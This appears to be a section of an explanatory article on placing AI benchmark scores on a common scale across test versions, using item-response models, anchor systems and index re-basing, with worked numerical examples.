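GPT-4's published score in 2024 was even lower, at 43%. That test used a ReAct harness, in which the model wrote its actions as ordinary text and the software tried to extract the commands. The 2026 harness uses the structured tool calls that providers now support. This change is the most likely reason for the six-point difference between 43% and 49%, though Styles and Miller did not isolate its effect.

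The best agent in 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 97.7%. That is 41 points above GPT-4's 57% on the corrected test. Comparing it with the published 43% would overstate the progress as 55 points. Some of the 41 points may come from memorization, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024.

Adding eight points to every old score would be a mistake, because the corrections help some agents more than others. They directly affected between 56 and about 95 tasks, or 8% to 14% of the test. An agent that couldn't do those tasks anyway gains nothing from fairer grading, so Llama 2 70B, which scored 3% in 2024, probably would not have reached 11%. A nearly perfect agent could gain as much as 14 points. GPT-4's gain, equivalent to 55 tasks, is large for so few corrected items. Clearer tool descriptions, which the agent sees on every task, may have contributed.

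### Linking versions with an item-response model

Item-response theory, which exam boards use to compare results from different years, replaces a constant adjustment with a curve. A common version gives the probability of success as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the system's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system succeeds half the time. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. The simple mixed model described earlier is the same formula with *a* = 1 for every item. Rearranging gives a straight line:

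log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

The left side is called the log-odds of success.

Two versions of a test can be linked through common items or common systems. With common items, a new system's results on the old items give its ability on the old scale, which helps show how hard the new items are. For example, the 61 tasks that did not need fixing in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* could link it to version 2.0. Linking requires results for each task, and contamination of the old items would distort the link.

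With common systems, the same anchors take both versions. Suppose that anchors P and Q score 50% and 73% on the old version. The evaluator sets that version's difficulty to 0 and its discrimination to 1, so P has an ability of 0 and Q an ability of 1. On the new version they score 12% and 50%, which are log-odds of about −2 and 0. This gives two equations:

*a*(0 − *b*) = −2

*a*(1 − *b*) = 0

The solution is *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, so the new version is harder and separates systems more sharply. Suppose a new system, R, scores 73% on the new version. The log-odds of that score are 1, so 2(*θ* − 1) = 1 and R's ability, *θ*, is 1.5. R would have scored about 82% on the old version.

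A constant adjustment would have put R's score above 100%. P and Q lost 38 and 23 points between the versions, an average of 30.5, and adding that average to R's 73% gives 103.5%.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same curve to connect entirely different tests. They treat each benchmark as one item and its average score as the probability of success:

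score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which is equivalent to discrimination. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the method needs enough models with scores on several benchmarks to link them.

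The data alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The team therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year. When the team refitted the scale 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, 95% of the estimates of this rate lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

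The trend is fairly robust, but scores on individual tests can differ from what it predicts. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A single number can't represent both strengths, and an evaluator who linked a coding test to an image test using only Claude models would overestimate the image test's difficulty.

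The method also has trouble with new, very difficult benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard such tests are. An anchor is most informative when it scores in the middle of the range on both versions.

The quality of the scores also limits how reliable the link is. Many came from outside sources with different scaffolds, and when a model had several scores from different set-ups, the team kept the highest. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale without adding any new answers. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

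### Re-basing the Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index combines several tests into one number, so its scale can change whenever Artificial Analysis replaces a test. In September 2026, the company removed GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy, and added two harder tests of professional work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below after an earlier overhaul, compared with 73 on the previous version, although the models had not become worse.

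Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, needed a consistent measure of capability to study how fast AI models lose market share. They recovered old scores from archived web pages and found that the company had re-based the index under an unchanged name at least five times, in addition to its named versions. For the same models, the median ratio of the new score to the old one ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. Re-basing alone would therefore have lowered a typical model's score from 50 to between 28 and 44.

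They linked the scores in two ways. Chain-linking uses the models that appear both before and after each change:

log(index) = model effect + date effect

The date effect fully absorbs the re-basing only if re-basing multiplies every model's score by the same factor. This is at best approximately true, because replacing an easy test with a hard one affects strong and weak models differently.

The second method was an item-response model of the separate test results:

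*y* = *α* + *λθ* + error

Here *y* is a model's result on a test, converted to log-odds if it is a percentage. *λ* is the test's discrimination, and −*α*/*λ* is its difficulty. If more than half of the models changed score on a test between two dates, and the median change was at least one point, it counted as a new test from then on. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o defines zero. It also helps link the tests on a common scale, because it has results on 17 tests or versions of tests from 2024 to 2026.

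The two methods' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence for the order of the models but not for the distances between them, and both methods use the same company's data. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provided a better check. When Zhang and his co-authors measured capability with that index instead, their estimate of how fast competition makes a model obsolete changed by only about 3%.

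Artificial Analysis now uses an anchor in one part of its index. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests added in September, gives agents Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The anchor is GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, with its rating fixed at 1000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company freezes each model's contribution to the index when it adds the model, so models added later can't shift that contribution, but later comparisons can't correct it either.

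### Testing whether the anchors have changed

All these links assume that an anchor had the same ability each time it was tested. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption and give each model version its own entry. When a general name starts to point to updated weights, they count that as a separate version. However, outsiders can't fully verify that a provider hasn't changed a hosted model.

In the worked example, suppose the provider had improved Q's ability from 1 to 1.5 before the new test without announcing it. Q would then score 73% on the new version, the same as R. An evaluator who still believed Q's ability was 1 would conclude R's was also 1. They would estimate R's score on the old version at 73% instead of 82%, and so miss R's lead over the original Q.

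Detecting this problem takes at least three anchors, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. For example, a third anchor with an ability of 2 should score 88% on the new version, but the line through P and the altered Q predicts 98%. That ten-point gap would be a sign that one of the anchors had changed or that the new version measures something different.

The safest course is to run every anchor on both versions at about the same time, as Styles and Miller did with GPT-4. If they had compared GPT-4's new score only with the published 43%, they would have credited the corrections with 14 points instead of eight. Rerunning the old version also tests the anchor directly, because its new score there should match its stored one, apart from random variation. If the old version no longer works, an open-weight model is a better anchor than a hosted one, since the evaluator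 can keep its files.

Ho and colleagues replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks as the reference point and found that the estimates barely moved. This shows that the fit doesn't depend much on which benchmark defines zero, but it doesn't test the assumption that a model stays the same between tests. A model that had changed would distort the scale whichever benchmark they used.

With several anchors, evaluators can also estimate how uncertain a converted score is. Suppose five anchors of similar ability gain 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points from a correction. The 95% interval for the average gain is 8 ± 2 points. For one old system that nobody can rerun, the interval is 8 ± 5 points, because its gain may differ from the average as much as the anchors' gains do. More runs of the same five anchors would not remove those differences. The wider interval still assumes that the old system resembles the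 anchors, which is doubtful if they are all much newer.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, propose a rule for deciding whether two versions belong in one series. If the anchors' scores all shift by about the same amount and their ranking stays stable, maintainers can present the results as linked, together with the version numbers and anchor results. Otherwise they should keep the versions in separate series. A link holds only for the kind of system the anchors represent, so results from complete agents can't link scores for models in a shared scaffold.

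The rule gives no figure for "about the same amount" and is too strict for raw percentages. P and Q shifted by 38 and 23 points, yet one formula accounted for both. It makes more sense to fit the curve first and then check whether it predicts each anchor's score from the others. If it doesn't, the maintainers should publish separate series, as τ²-bench's maintainers do for versions 1.x and 2.0.
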